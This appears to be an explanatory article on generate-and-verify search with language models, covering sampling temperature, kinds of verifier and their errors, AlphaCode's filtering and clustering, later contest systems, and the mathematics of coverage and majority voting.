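# Generate-and-verify search with language models, and why verification is harder to generalise than generation

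## Generators, verifiers and the search loop that joins them

Generate-and-verify search is a way of solving problems with a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. The model acts as the generator and produces several complete answers, called candidates, to one problem. A verifier, which may be a computer program, another model or a person, then accepts, rejects or scores each candidate, and the system submits one that the verifier accepted or scored highly. A well-known early example is AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) cites it because its results kept improving up to a million samples per problem.

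In a much smaller example, someone asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest number in a list. The generator writes three versions, and the person has two test lists with known answers.

### How one prompt yields different answers

A language model writes one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial by Hydari and Iqbal (2026), explains that the model first computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software called a decoder turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The model then scores the whole vocabulary again. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 9.5 × 10⁹³ different passages of twenty tokens.

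Most decoders pick by lottery, and temperature sets how even the odds are. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Hydari and Iqbal work this through for a toy customer-support system with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

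| Next token (score) | Chance at temperature 0.5 | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order (2.5) | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| Escalate case (1.35) | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Ask for clarification (1.0) | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| Deny request (−1.0) | 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

The scores are the same in every column. Sampling picks the highest-scoring option about 87% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and less than half the time at 2.

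One unlikely draw can change everything after it, because the model conditions each later token on the text so far. Suppose the generator has written code that sorts the list from smallest to largest and must now choose which position to return. If the next token is the digit 1, the program, which we'll call Front, returns the second number from the front, since Python counts from zero. If the next token is a minus sign, the position becomes −2 and the program, Back, returns the second number from the end. In another run, the generator draws the word "set" a little earlier, which removes repeated numbers in Python, and then takes the second number from the end. We'll call that program Distinct. The three programs have nearly the same text, but only some of them work.

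At a temperature of 0 the decoder always takes the highest-scoring token, so every run should give the same answer, but runs can still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the remaining variation to server load. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, that order affects the sums. These accidental differences do not replace deliberate sampling. Some providers no longer let callers set the temperature. An error message in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* shows GPT-5 nano rejecting any value except the default of 1, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 has dropped its sampling parameters.

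How much randomness helps depends on the question. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) gave four open models questions in coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate followed one of two curves. On some questions, the model always succeeded at temperature 0 and succeeded less often as the temperature rose. On the rest, it always failed at 0, did best at some higher temperature, and then got worse as errors and nonsense became more common. Repeated sampling can only help with the second kind of question, because a single run at temperature 0 already answers the first kind correctly.

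The best sampling temperature also tends to rise with the number of samples. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, notes that the study of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, found an optimum near 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for a hundred. Jeong attributes the shift to the mixture of tasks. For any single task, the temperature that gives the best chance in one try also gives the best chance in a hundred, so the usual explanation, that a large budget rewards variety, is incomplete. In one of Jeong's worked examples, half the tasks are easy, and their success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.30 as the temperature goes from 0 to 1. The other half are hard, and their success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.40. With one draw per task, the best temperature is 0, because the easy tasks lose more than the hard ones gain. With ten draws, at least one will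 probably solve an easy task at any of these temperatures, so the hard tasks matter more and the optimum moves to about 0.67. Jeong also constructs a mixture in which the optimum falls as the number of samples grows.

If different questions favour different temperatures, spreading the samples over several may help. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that this raised the model Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 13.3 points compared with a fixed temperature of 0.6. Orly and colleagues found that their best possible mixture beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some budgets, but that a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples recovered much of that gain.

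### Propose, check, keep or discard, submit

The system then runs each of the three candidates on the two test lists. The last column of the table shows what each program would return for a list that the tests do not include.

| Candidate | 3, 1, 2 (answer: 2) | 10, 40, 20, 30 (answer: 30) | Verdict | 5, 5, 3 (not tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 2 | 20 | reject | 5 |
| Back | 2 | 30 | accept | 5 |
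| Distinct | 2 | 30 | accept | 3 |

Front passes on the shorter list by luck, because the second of three numbers is the same from either end, but it fails on the longer one. The system discards Front and keeps Back and Distinct. It has to submit one of them, and both passed both tests. If the person wanted the second-largest distinct value, Back is wrong, because it returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3. The tests couldn't reveal this fault because neither list contains a repeated number. A system that chooses between the two at random will submit the faulty program half the time.

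Some systems draw a fixed number of candidates and then choose one. Others keep drawing until a candidate passes and submit that one, so the outcome in this example depends on whether Back or Distinct comes up first. Both designs draw candidates independently. *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of verifier design, calls this parallel scaling and contrasts it with sequential scaling, where each attempt builds on the one before. For example, a sequential system might show the generator Front's failed test and ask for a repair. Many systems combine the two approaches.

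Brown and colleagues split the success of the loop into two properties, coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. Precision is how often the system can select the correct candidates from the rest. The second-largest-number task has no coverage problem, since Distinct is among the candidates, but selection may fail.

### Kinds of verifier

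Tests are the usual check for code, and they take little effort because a machine runs the candidate program and compares its output with the expected answer. A proof checker confirms that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the rules, provided that the statement and the proof are written in a formal language such as Lean. Tests and proof checkers are both exact checks, meaning mechanical procedures whose result needs no judgement.

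Majority voting needs no outside check. The system draws many answers and submits the most frequent one. This relies on correct answers agreeing while mistakes differ, but sometimes the mistakes agree too. For the list 5, 5, 3, Front and Back both return 5 and only Distinct returns 3, so a vote among the three would wrongly choose 5. A program must also be able to tell whether two answers match, which is easy for numbers but impractical for essays.

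For subjects without an exact check, developers often use learned verifiers. A reward model is trained to give each candidate a numerical score. It can score only the final answer or each step of the reasoning, and *Evaluating the Role of Verifiers in Test-Time Scaling for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tried both on legal questions, including a bar exam. A language-model judge is instead prompted to assess the candidate. V and colleagues note that a general model used as a judge often does worse on reasoning benchmarks than one trained for the role. People can judge a wider range of work than any of these verifiers, but expert judgement takes time and money, which is the reason *FUSE* (2026) gives for using models as verifiers.

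A verifier can accept or reject each candidate on its own, or it can rank several and pick the best. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reserves the word "verification" for the first and calls the second "ranking", though it acknowledges that the boundary is blurred in practice. Much of the literature uses "verifier" for both. The difference matters when every candidate is bad. If the generator had produced only three copies of Front, the tests would have rejected them all, and the system could have drawn more candidates or reported failure. Best-of-N, the standard form of ranking, draws N candidates and submits the one with the highest score, however low that score is. A developer can add a minimum score, but then has to choose its value. However, a good ranker could have separated Back from Distinct, which the two tests could not.

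### Wrong verdicts

A false positive is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct candidate that it rejects. False negatives often come from trivial differences in form. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) give the example of a program that compares answers character by character and therefore treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different. They cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

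False positives are a more serious problem for search than false negatives. Stroebl and colleagues observe that after a false negative the system can draw another sample, and it will eventually succeed unless the verifier rejects every correct answer. Drawing more samples does not fix a false positive, because the system cannot tell the accepted wrong answer from a correct one.

The share of accepted candidates that are wrong depends on the generator as well as on the tests. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this share for programs written by Qwen3-4B, using only each problem's public tests as the verifier. On the CodeContests benchmark, the tests rejected 91% of the wrong programs, and 21% of the programs that passed were wrong. On another benchmark, TACO, the tests rejected 88% of the wrong programs, but 65% of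 the programs that passed were wrong. The main reason for the difference is that the model was right less often on TACO. The figures imply that about one program in four was correct on CodeContests and about one in sixteen on TACO. When correct programs are that rare, even tests that reject most wrong programs can accept more wrong programs than correct ones.

Whether Back is wrong depends on the specification, which states what counts as a correct answer. "The second-largest number" could mean either 5 or 3 when the input is 5, 5, 3. A third test with a repeated number would settle which is meant and would reject Back, but someone has to notice the ambiguity before they can write that test.

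Researchers often compare real verifiers with an oracle, an idealised verifier that never errs, to find the best result that selection could give. Brown and colleagues did this for school mathematics problems by checking candidates against the answer key, which isn't available for new problems. Stroebl and colleagues also count proof checkers as oracles, because a proof that passes is certain to be correct. This is true for the formal statement, but Gupta and Joshi add that Lean cannot certify that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind, so there can still be errors in the specification.

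The same verdicts can also train the generator. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Gupta and Joshi trace to the Tülu 3 training recipe, the model answers a prompt several times and an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Back would get the same reward as Distinct, so the model would learn the bug along with the correct program.

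### The generator is general and the check is not

No single verifier can reliably check the full range of answers that one model can generate. Given a different prompt, the generator that wrote the three sorting programs could draft a contract or suggest a diagnosis, but the two tests would be useless for checking either. They would be useless even for a function that returns the third-largest number. Stroebl and colleagues note that most domains have no oracle, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits RLVR to tasks whose outputs can be verified objectively. A language-model judge can assess answers on as many subjects as the generator can, but its judgments may be unreliable. When Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B search its own answers to olympiad problems for errors, it flagged only 12.5% of the wrong ones.

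## How AlphaCode samples, filters and clusters programs

Each programming contest problem includes a few example inputs with their correct outputs, which can serve as tests. DeepMind built AlphaCode around these examples. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested it on problems from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests, in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*.

A contestant reads several paragraphs describing a problem, works out an algorithm, writes the program and submits it to a server. The server runs it on hidden tests, which are longer and harder than the examples, and reports whether it passed them all. A correct program fails if it is too slow, and contestants lose points for wrong submissions. To match these conditions, DeepMind set no limit on how many programs AlphaCode could write but let it submit only ten per problem.

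One Codeforces problem, Backspace, gives two strings of letters. Someone types the first string but can replace any keystroke with Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether the second string can result. The problem statement gives four examples: ababa can become ba but not bb, aaa cannot become aaaa, and aababa can become ababa. A program that checked only whether the first string ends with the second would get all four right. But it would wrongly say that abcd cannot become ab, which results from typing abc and then pressing Backspace instead of d.

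### Training the generator and varying its samples

DeepMind first trained the models on 715 gigabytes of public code in twelve programming languages from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The models could then write code but could solve very few contest problems. DeepMind trained them further on CodeContests, a collection of 13,328 past problems, most with hundreds of human submissions. With 100,000 samples per problem, a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 21.5% of new problems, but only 10.5% without the GitHub stage.

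The collection includes both correct and wrong submissions. DeepMind labelled each one during training and always asked for a correct solution in the test-time prompt. The training objective, GOLD, also suited a system that needs only one success. Ordinary training pushes a model to give some probability to every solution it is shown. GOLD scales the training signal for each token by roughly the square root of the probability the model already gives it, so solutions unlike those the model would write have less influence on training.

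All the training data was older than the 117 validation problems that DeepMind used to compare versions of the system. When Li and colleagues split the problems at random instead, they could solve 4.1% of the validation problems just by submitting one stored solution from each training problem, compared with none under the split by date.

A million samples are of little use if they are nearly all the same, so AlphaCode varied the programming language and the prompt. It wrote half its programs in Python and half in C++, and put a random difficulty rating and random tags into each prompt. Codeforces gives its past problems such ratings and tags, for example "greedy" or "number theory", but contestants can't see them during a contest. The sampling temperature was 0.25. One validation problem gives a prime number P and asks for two different numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide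 P. A program can search for a pair, or it can print 2 and P − 1, which always leave a remainder of 1. In about 2,000 samples with each tag, the model solved this problem 29 times with "number theory" and 9 times with "brute force".

Giving each sample its own random tags helped the one-billion-parameter model about as much as giving every sample the true tags. The model solved 13.5% of problems with separate random tags and 13.3% with the true tags, compared with 11.9% when all the samples for a problem shared one random set.

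### From a million programs to ten

The largest model had 41 billion parameters. For a typical problem, its million samples shrank as follows:

| Stage | Programs left |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 1,000,000 |
| Running the example tests | about 7,300 |
| Clustering by behaviour on 50 new inputs | at most 8,192 enter |
| Submission | at most 10 |

The second figure is an average, based on 0.73% of samples passing the examples. The number that passed varied greatly between problems, from none for about one problem in thirteen to tens of thousands for some others.

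The examples are a weak verifier. AlphaCode generated at least one program that passed them on 92% of the validation problems, but the full system solved only 34%. On more than half of the problems, it had programs that passed the examples, but all ten submissions failed. These failures include problems where it generated no correct program and problems where it generated one but did not submit it.

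Many of the 7,300 programs do the same thing with different code, so submitting ten at random would waste some of the submissions. To group equivalent programs, AlphaCode used a second model, which DeepMind had trained to generate new test inputs from a problem description. The system ran the remaining programs on 50 of these inputs and clustered those that produced identical outputs. It then submitted one program from each cluster, from largest to smallest, up to a total of ten. If there were fewer than ten clusters, it returned to the largest and repeated the process with different programs.

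### Why clustering works as a vote

The correct outputs for the new inputs are unknown, so this step can show which programs produce the same 50 outputs but not which programs are correct. As in majority voting, correct programs should agree more often than wrong ones, and Li and colleagues suggest this is why taking the largest clusters first worked best.

This is a majority vote with ten winners instead of one. Suppose thousands of samples for Backspace wrongly check only how the first string ends. If one of the new inputs is abcd and ab, these samples output "no" and correct programs output "yes", so they fall into different groups. The mistaken group may be larger, but it uses only one submission. A correct program is still submitted as long as its group is among the ten largest.

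The vote is less reliable when a problem accepts several different outputs, as about a quarter of the validation problems did, because two correct programs can print different answers and land in different clusters. The model that writes the test inputs also produced some invalid ones, on which correct programs may print different answers.

The table shows the share of validation problems solved with ten submissions. Without clustering, the system chose at random among the programs that passed the examples.

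| Samples per problem | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 12.4% | 17.3% | 21.5% | 24.2% |
| The same, with clustering | 12.2% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.4% |
| 41 billion parameters | 16.9% | 23.9% | 28.2% | 31.8% |
| The same, with clustering | 21.0% | 26.2% | 31.8% | 34.2% |

For both models, clustering 100,000 samples did as well as drawing a million without clustering. At 1,000 samples, clustering did not help the smaller model, probably because only about six samples pass the examples on average, and the system can submit all six. The larger model gained four points at that sample size, but less than one point on a separate set of test problems.

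Each tenfold increase in the number of samples added between two and seven points, so gaining the next few points after a million samples would require ten million. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the tests used to measure it accepted many programs that would be too slow for a real contest.

### Contest results and the gap to perfect selection

Codeforces applies its own full tests, so the results there don't have this fault. After the contests had ended, DeepMind entered programs for all ten contests of December 2021 with more than 5,000 participants, simulating a live run on 7,500 of Google's AI chips. AlphaCode's average rank was in the top 54.3%, or slightly below the middle. The rank depends partly on assumptions about speed, and would have been 48.4% with no time penalty and 77.2% with the largest possible one. For problems with several acceptable answers, DeepMind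 changed the example outputs to the most common human answer, which affected about five of the problems AlphaCode solved. Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, had been sceptical beforehand, but compared the system to "a promising new competitor" in DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022).

AlphaCode's performance depends mostly on filtering programs with the example tests. Without this filter, drawing more samples would not help, because ten programs picked at random from a million are no more likely to include a correct one than the first ten. Li and colleagues confirmed that the solve rate stayed flat without filtering. They also found that an oracle that could submit every sample would solve many more problems than filtering and clustering did.

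One of the easiest contest problems shows how much AlphaCode's results depended on luck. In the first run, AlphaCode failed to solve it in ten submissions, although its pool of programs contained a correct one. DeepMind repeated the evaluation twice with the same pool, but in a different order and with new inputs for clustering. With the submission limit lifted, AlphaCode made 345 wrong submissions before the correct one in the second run, and seven in the third.

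A later system, OpenAI's o1-ioi, allows an estimate of the gap in points. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes its entry in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students with six problems worth 100 points each. Problems are divided into subtasks that earn partial credit, and contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. OpenAI sampled 10,000 programs for each subtask and chose among them using clustering, example tests and a learned verifier. This earned 213 points, while 50 random submissions per problem would have earned 156 on average. Submitting 10,000 programs per problem would have earned 362, just enough for a gold medal. A fairly elaborate selection method therefore gained little more than a quarter of the points that perfect selection would have added over random choice.

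### What AlphaCode 2 changed

AlphaCode 2 kept the same stages but replaced the models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a family of generators based on Gemini Pro, one of Google's general language models. They generated up to a million C++ programs per problem, each sampled at a random temperature. About 5% passed the examples, leaving 50,000 programs on average, compared with a pass rate of under 1% for AlphaCode. The system again grouped the remaining programs by behaviour and kept the ten largest clusters.

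AlphaCode had no way of choosing between programs in the same cluster, which agree on the test inputs but may differ on other inputs or in speed. Google DeepMind added a final step to make this choice, training another copy of Gemini Pro as a verifier to estimate the probability that a program is correct. It still used the vote to choose ten clusters, and used the verifier only to pick the program with the highest estimate from each cluster for submission.

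On 77 problems from 12 contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% and the original AlphaCode 25%. Google DeepMind estimates that AlphaCode 2 performed better than 85% of contestants. With about 100 samples per problem, it did as well as AlphaCode with a million. This is evidence of a better generator more than of better selection, since only about five of the 100 programs pass the examples and are left to choose from. The researchers did not publish results without the scorer, so its contribution is unknown.

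The AlphaCode 2 Technical Report describes the system as too expensive to run widely and heavily reliant on filtering out bad programs. When human programmers specified extra properties that a solution should have, to be used as additional filters, AlphaCode 2 passed the 90th percentile, so a better verifier could still improve its results.

The vote has since failed a harder test. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, drew 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They then compared ways of choosing 50 submissions per problem:

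| Which programs to submit first | Points out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 300 |
| Longest reasoning before the answer | 277 |
| Largest clusters | 300 |
| Clusters whose outputs are most common among all programs | 314 |
| Winners of a tournament judged by the model | 447 |

Ranking clusters by size was no better than chance. In the tournament, the model compared one program from each cluster with programs from ten other clusters chosen at random, then ranked the clusters by wins. This ranking was enough for a gold medal. AlphaCode first filtered programs on the example tests, but Samadi and colleagues did not, so their vote included programs that AlphaCode would have discarded. Voting is probably also less reliable on very hard questions, because if only a handful of 5,000 programs are correct, a popular wrong idea can easily produce a larger cluster. Clustering still reduced the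 number of comparisons the model had to make.

### Davis's two objections

In *A short comment on AlphaCode* (Davis, 2022), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called AlphaCode astonishing but compared its method to monkeys typing *Hamlet*. He wrote that DeepMind had trained the monkeys very well but still needed a lot of them.

The first concerns length. AlphaCode needed a million samples to solve about a third of problems whose solutions ran to some 20 lines. Davis expected the number of samples to grow exponentially with the length of the program, and suggested that 200 lines might take 10⁶⁰ samples, though he added that only an experiment could settle it. The figure follows if a long program consists of ten 20-line parts, each part takes a million tries, and a sample counts only if all ten parts are right at once:

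(10⁶)¹⁰ = 10⁶⁰

By the same formula, a better generator needs far fewer samples. If the model gets each part right half the time, about one sample in a thousand will be entirely correct, compared with about one in three if it gets each part right nine times in ten. The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of parts, but it is manageable. AlphaCode 2 made this kind of improvement less than two years later, reducing the samples needed from a million to a hundred.

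Repair is a more direct answer, because it removes the need for all ten parts to be right at once. If a programmer can test each part and rewrite only the faulty ones, the tries add up instead of multiplying, so ten parts that need a million tries each take ten million in total. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, can do some of this within a single sample. OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1 to run code as it works and revise what fails. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file software projects, o1 completed 64% at the first attempt. Long programs have not turned out to need anything like 10⁶⁰ samples, though none of this tests Davis's prediction exactly, since that would require measuring how many samples one fixed model needs as programs get longer.

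Davis's second objection was that AlphaCode depended completely on the supplied examples. He estimated that its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100 without them, while human contestants could usually still manage. The flat results without filtering show that he was right about AlphaCode's dependence.

Later models depend much less on the examples. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that OpenAI's o1-ioi reached a Codeforces rating of 1807 without any filter, better than 93% of contestants. Discarding programs that failed the examples raised this to 2092, and the complete selection method raised it to 2214. AlphaCode's estimated rating was 1238 with all its filtering and clustering. The comparison is imperfect because a model that can run code may already have tried the examples while reasoning. HackerRank Astra avoids this problem because it gives the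 model no tests.

OpenAI's next model, o3, can make its own examples. When a solution is hard to check, o3 often writes a second program that is slow but simple, and compares the outputs of the two. For Backspace, the slow program could try every choice of keys. A string of eight letters allows only 256 choices, so the program would finish at once, and any disagreement on short strings would reveal a bug in one of the programs. This strategy emerged during reinforcement learning and was not designed by hand.

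Because of such habits, o3 needed little help selecting programs. OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs for each 2024 IOI problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, earning 396 points, enough for gold. When Samadi and colleagues applied a similar rule to gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 problems, it did worse than random choice, so o3 probably succeeded more because its programs were good than because of the rule. Davis's point still holds in a weaker form, since a model can write its own slow checker only because contest problems define the right answer exactly.

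### Feeding scores back to the generator

AlphaCode drew all its samples independently, so a program that nearly worked was of no help in writing the next one. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, uses the verifier's scores to choose what goes into the next prompt. The user supplies a program that scores solutions and a simple starting program with one function left open to change. The system then repeats a short cycle:

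1. It picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores, and puts them in a prompt from worse to better.
2. The language model writes what should be the next version.
3. The system runs the new version and scores the result.
4. If the program works, the system stores it with its score, where a later prompt may use it.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, so that one early success doesn't crowd out every other idea. From time to time it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts them from the best programs in the others. One problem it was given was to find the largest set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each dimension, such that no three lie on a line. The best known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can check such a set exactly and score it by counting the points.

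AlphaEvolve, its successor from May 2025, uses Gemini models to edit whole programs instead of a single function and can optimise several scores at once. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Both systems need a score that reflects partial progress. If the verifier only accepted or rejected programs, every program before the first success would get the same result, and the system would have no basis for choosing which one to build on.

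Contest results show the same effect. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that works in rounds. In each round, the model writes 200 programs, and the system submits ten that differ as much as possible. The judge returns a score for each subtask. The next prompt includes the best score so far on every subtask and three earlier programs, chosen to keep what works, fill the gaps and preserve some variety. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions the IOI allows.

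On the 2025 IOI problems, the larger of NVIDIA's two models scored 344 points after one round and 502 after five. An oracle choosing from 200 independent programs would have scored 505. The first round therefore lost about 160 points to poor selection. Later rounds recovered nearly all of them using the judge's feedback, although they also drew more programs. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a contest for university teams, gives no partial credit. On its problems, the model improved from 9.0 solved to 9.6 in two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail result alone gives the model too little information.

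### Contest programming in 2026

AI systems now beat the best human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 ICPC World Finals within the five-hour limit. According to The Decoder's later article *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), the general model GPT-5 solved 11 of them. An experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions, and no human team managed it.

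In July 2026, OpenAI competed against the finalists of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan. It solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). It scored 8,300 points, and the runner-up scored 4,300. OpenAI also won the other division, where contestants compete for the best score on an open-ended task. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had already beaten 804 people in an AtCoder contest of that kind, with an agent that used extra computation on several companies' models. NVIDIA ran its system during the 2026 IOI, unofficially but under the contestants' limits on time and submissions. It scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27.

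These systems still search, though OpenAI says little about how its own works. Borys Minaiev, who develops reasoning models there, described the AtCoder system as a model with a small amount of surrounding software to scale up computation. The system failed several times on the two hardest problems and needed about three hours to solve the first of them. Ficek and colleagues give much more detail about their system, which drew 200 programs per problem in each of the first four rounds of the live contest and 1,000 in the last. To choose among those 1,000, the model wrote new test inputs, much as AlphaCode's second model did, and a script to rank the programs by their behaviour. It is not clear that the larger last round helped. In five later runs without it, the system averaged 522 points and ranged from 495 to 546.

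That makes 1,800 programs per problem, compared with AlphaCode's million, but the amount of text fell by much less. AlphaCode's programs could be at most 768 tokens long, so a million of them came to at most 768 million tokens. On the 2025 IOI problems, NVIDIA's model wrote about 84,000 tokens per attempt, so 1,800 attempts come to about 150 million tokens, or roughly a fifth of AlphaCode's maximum. Most of those tokens are reasoning, in which the model does much of the trial and error that once took separate samples.

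## What repeated sampling gains and what verifier errors take away

AlphaCode solved a few more problems with each tenfold increase in samples. Basic probability explains why more samples help, and also why they help so slowly. Suppose a generator solves a certain problem with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. One try fails with probability 1 − p, and all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one candidate is correct is therefore

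1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once is about 10% in ten tries, about 63% in 100 and more than 99% in 500. Coverage, or pass@k, is the average of this chance for k tries over all the problems in a benchmark. A system can only score as high as its coverage if an oracle picks which candidate to submit.

### Estimating coverage from a batch of samples

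Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers draw N samples for a problem and count the correct ones, c. Using c/N in place of p gives too low an answer on average. The curve flattens as p rises, so underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. The Codex study avoided this bias with another formula, which Brown and colleagues also used. For each problem,

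pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. For example, if two of ten samples are correct and k is 5, there are 252 possible groups, and 56 of them contain only wrong samples. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%, whereas using c/N would give 67%. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

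### Why coverage rises slowly

On any one problem, each extra try reduces the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion, so the generator will probably succeed once k exceeds 1/p. But benchmarks mix easy problems with very hard ones. The table shows an invented benchmark with four equally common kinds of problem.

| Tries per problem | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
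| p = 10% | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| p = 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| p = 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| p = 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Average (coverage) | 3% | 19% | 43% | 68% | 91% |

After the first ten tries, each tenfold increase in tries adds 22 to 25 points to coverage, because it brings the next hardest group of problems within reach. Coverage would be almost a straight line if plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries.

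Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in real results. They tested Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of tries, k, but the unsolved share of all the problems fell only as a power law, roughly in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b. They proved that this happens when the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ and, under mild assumptions, only then. A smaller b means more of the problems are extremely hard.

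Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that each halving of the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many tries. If b is 0.3, that is about ten times as many.

A model's average success rate can be a poor guide to its coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems were all equally hard, ten tries each would cover 96% of them. Using the model's actual success rate on each problem, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calculates coverage of 61%. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model doesn't help much, since models tend to fail on the same problems. Splitting the samples between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B would have raised coverage by 5 points if their failures had been independent, but the actual gain was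 1.6 points.

### Gains measured in 2024

Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five benchmarks. Their best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to resolve real GitHub issues, such as bug reports. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt.

Repeated sampling could also save money. Using the same surrounding software for every model, Brown and colleagues compared five attempts by the cheap DeepSeek model with one attempt by each of two stronger models:

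| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These figures count an issue as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's tests. Stroebl and colleagues note that human-written tests are rarely available in practice, so a developer with a new bug report might have no way to tell which of the 250 attempts worked.

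Some of the largest relative gains came from very weak models. Gemma-2B's coverage of CodeContests problems rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On MATH, Pythia-160M's coverage rose from 0.27% to 57%. Some of Pythia's gain probably comes from lucky guesses, because only the final answer is checked and the model gets 10,000 tries at each problem. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and found more than 90% of it valid, but those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model, and the problems were easier. No Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 samples per problem.

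### Why majority voting levels off

For mathematics problems without an answer key, Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority voting, a reward model, and a combination of the two. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000, while the accuracy of the best selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. At 10,000 samples, the system still submitted a wrong answer to more than half the problems, even though the model had generated a correct answer to nearly all of them.

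With enough samples, a vote selects the generator's most common answer. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among thousands of samples will almost certainly be wrong. If no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, the correct answer will almost certainly win with the same 30%. More samples only make the winner more certain, so accuracy levels off at the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct.

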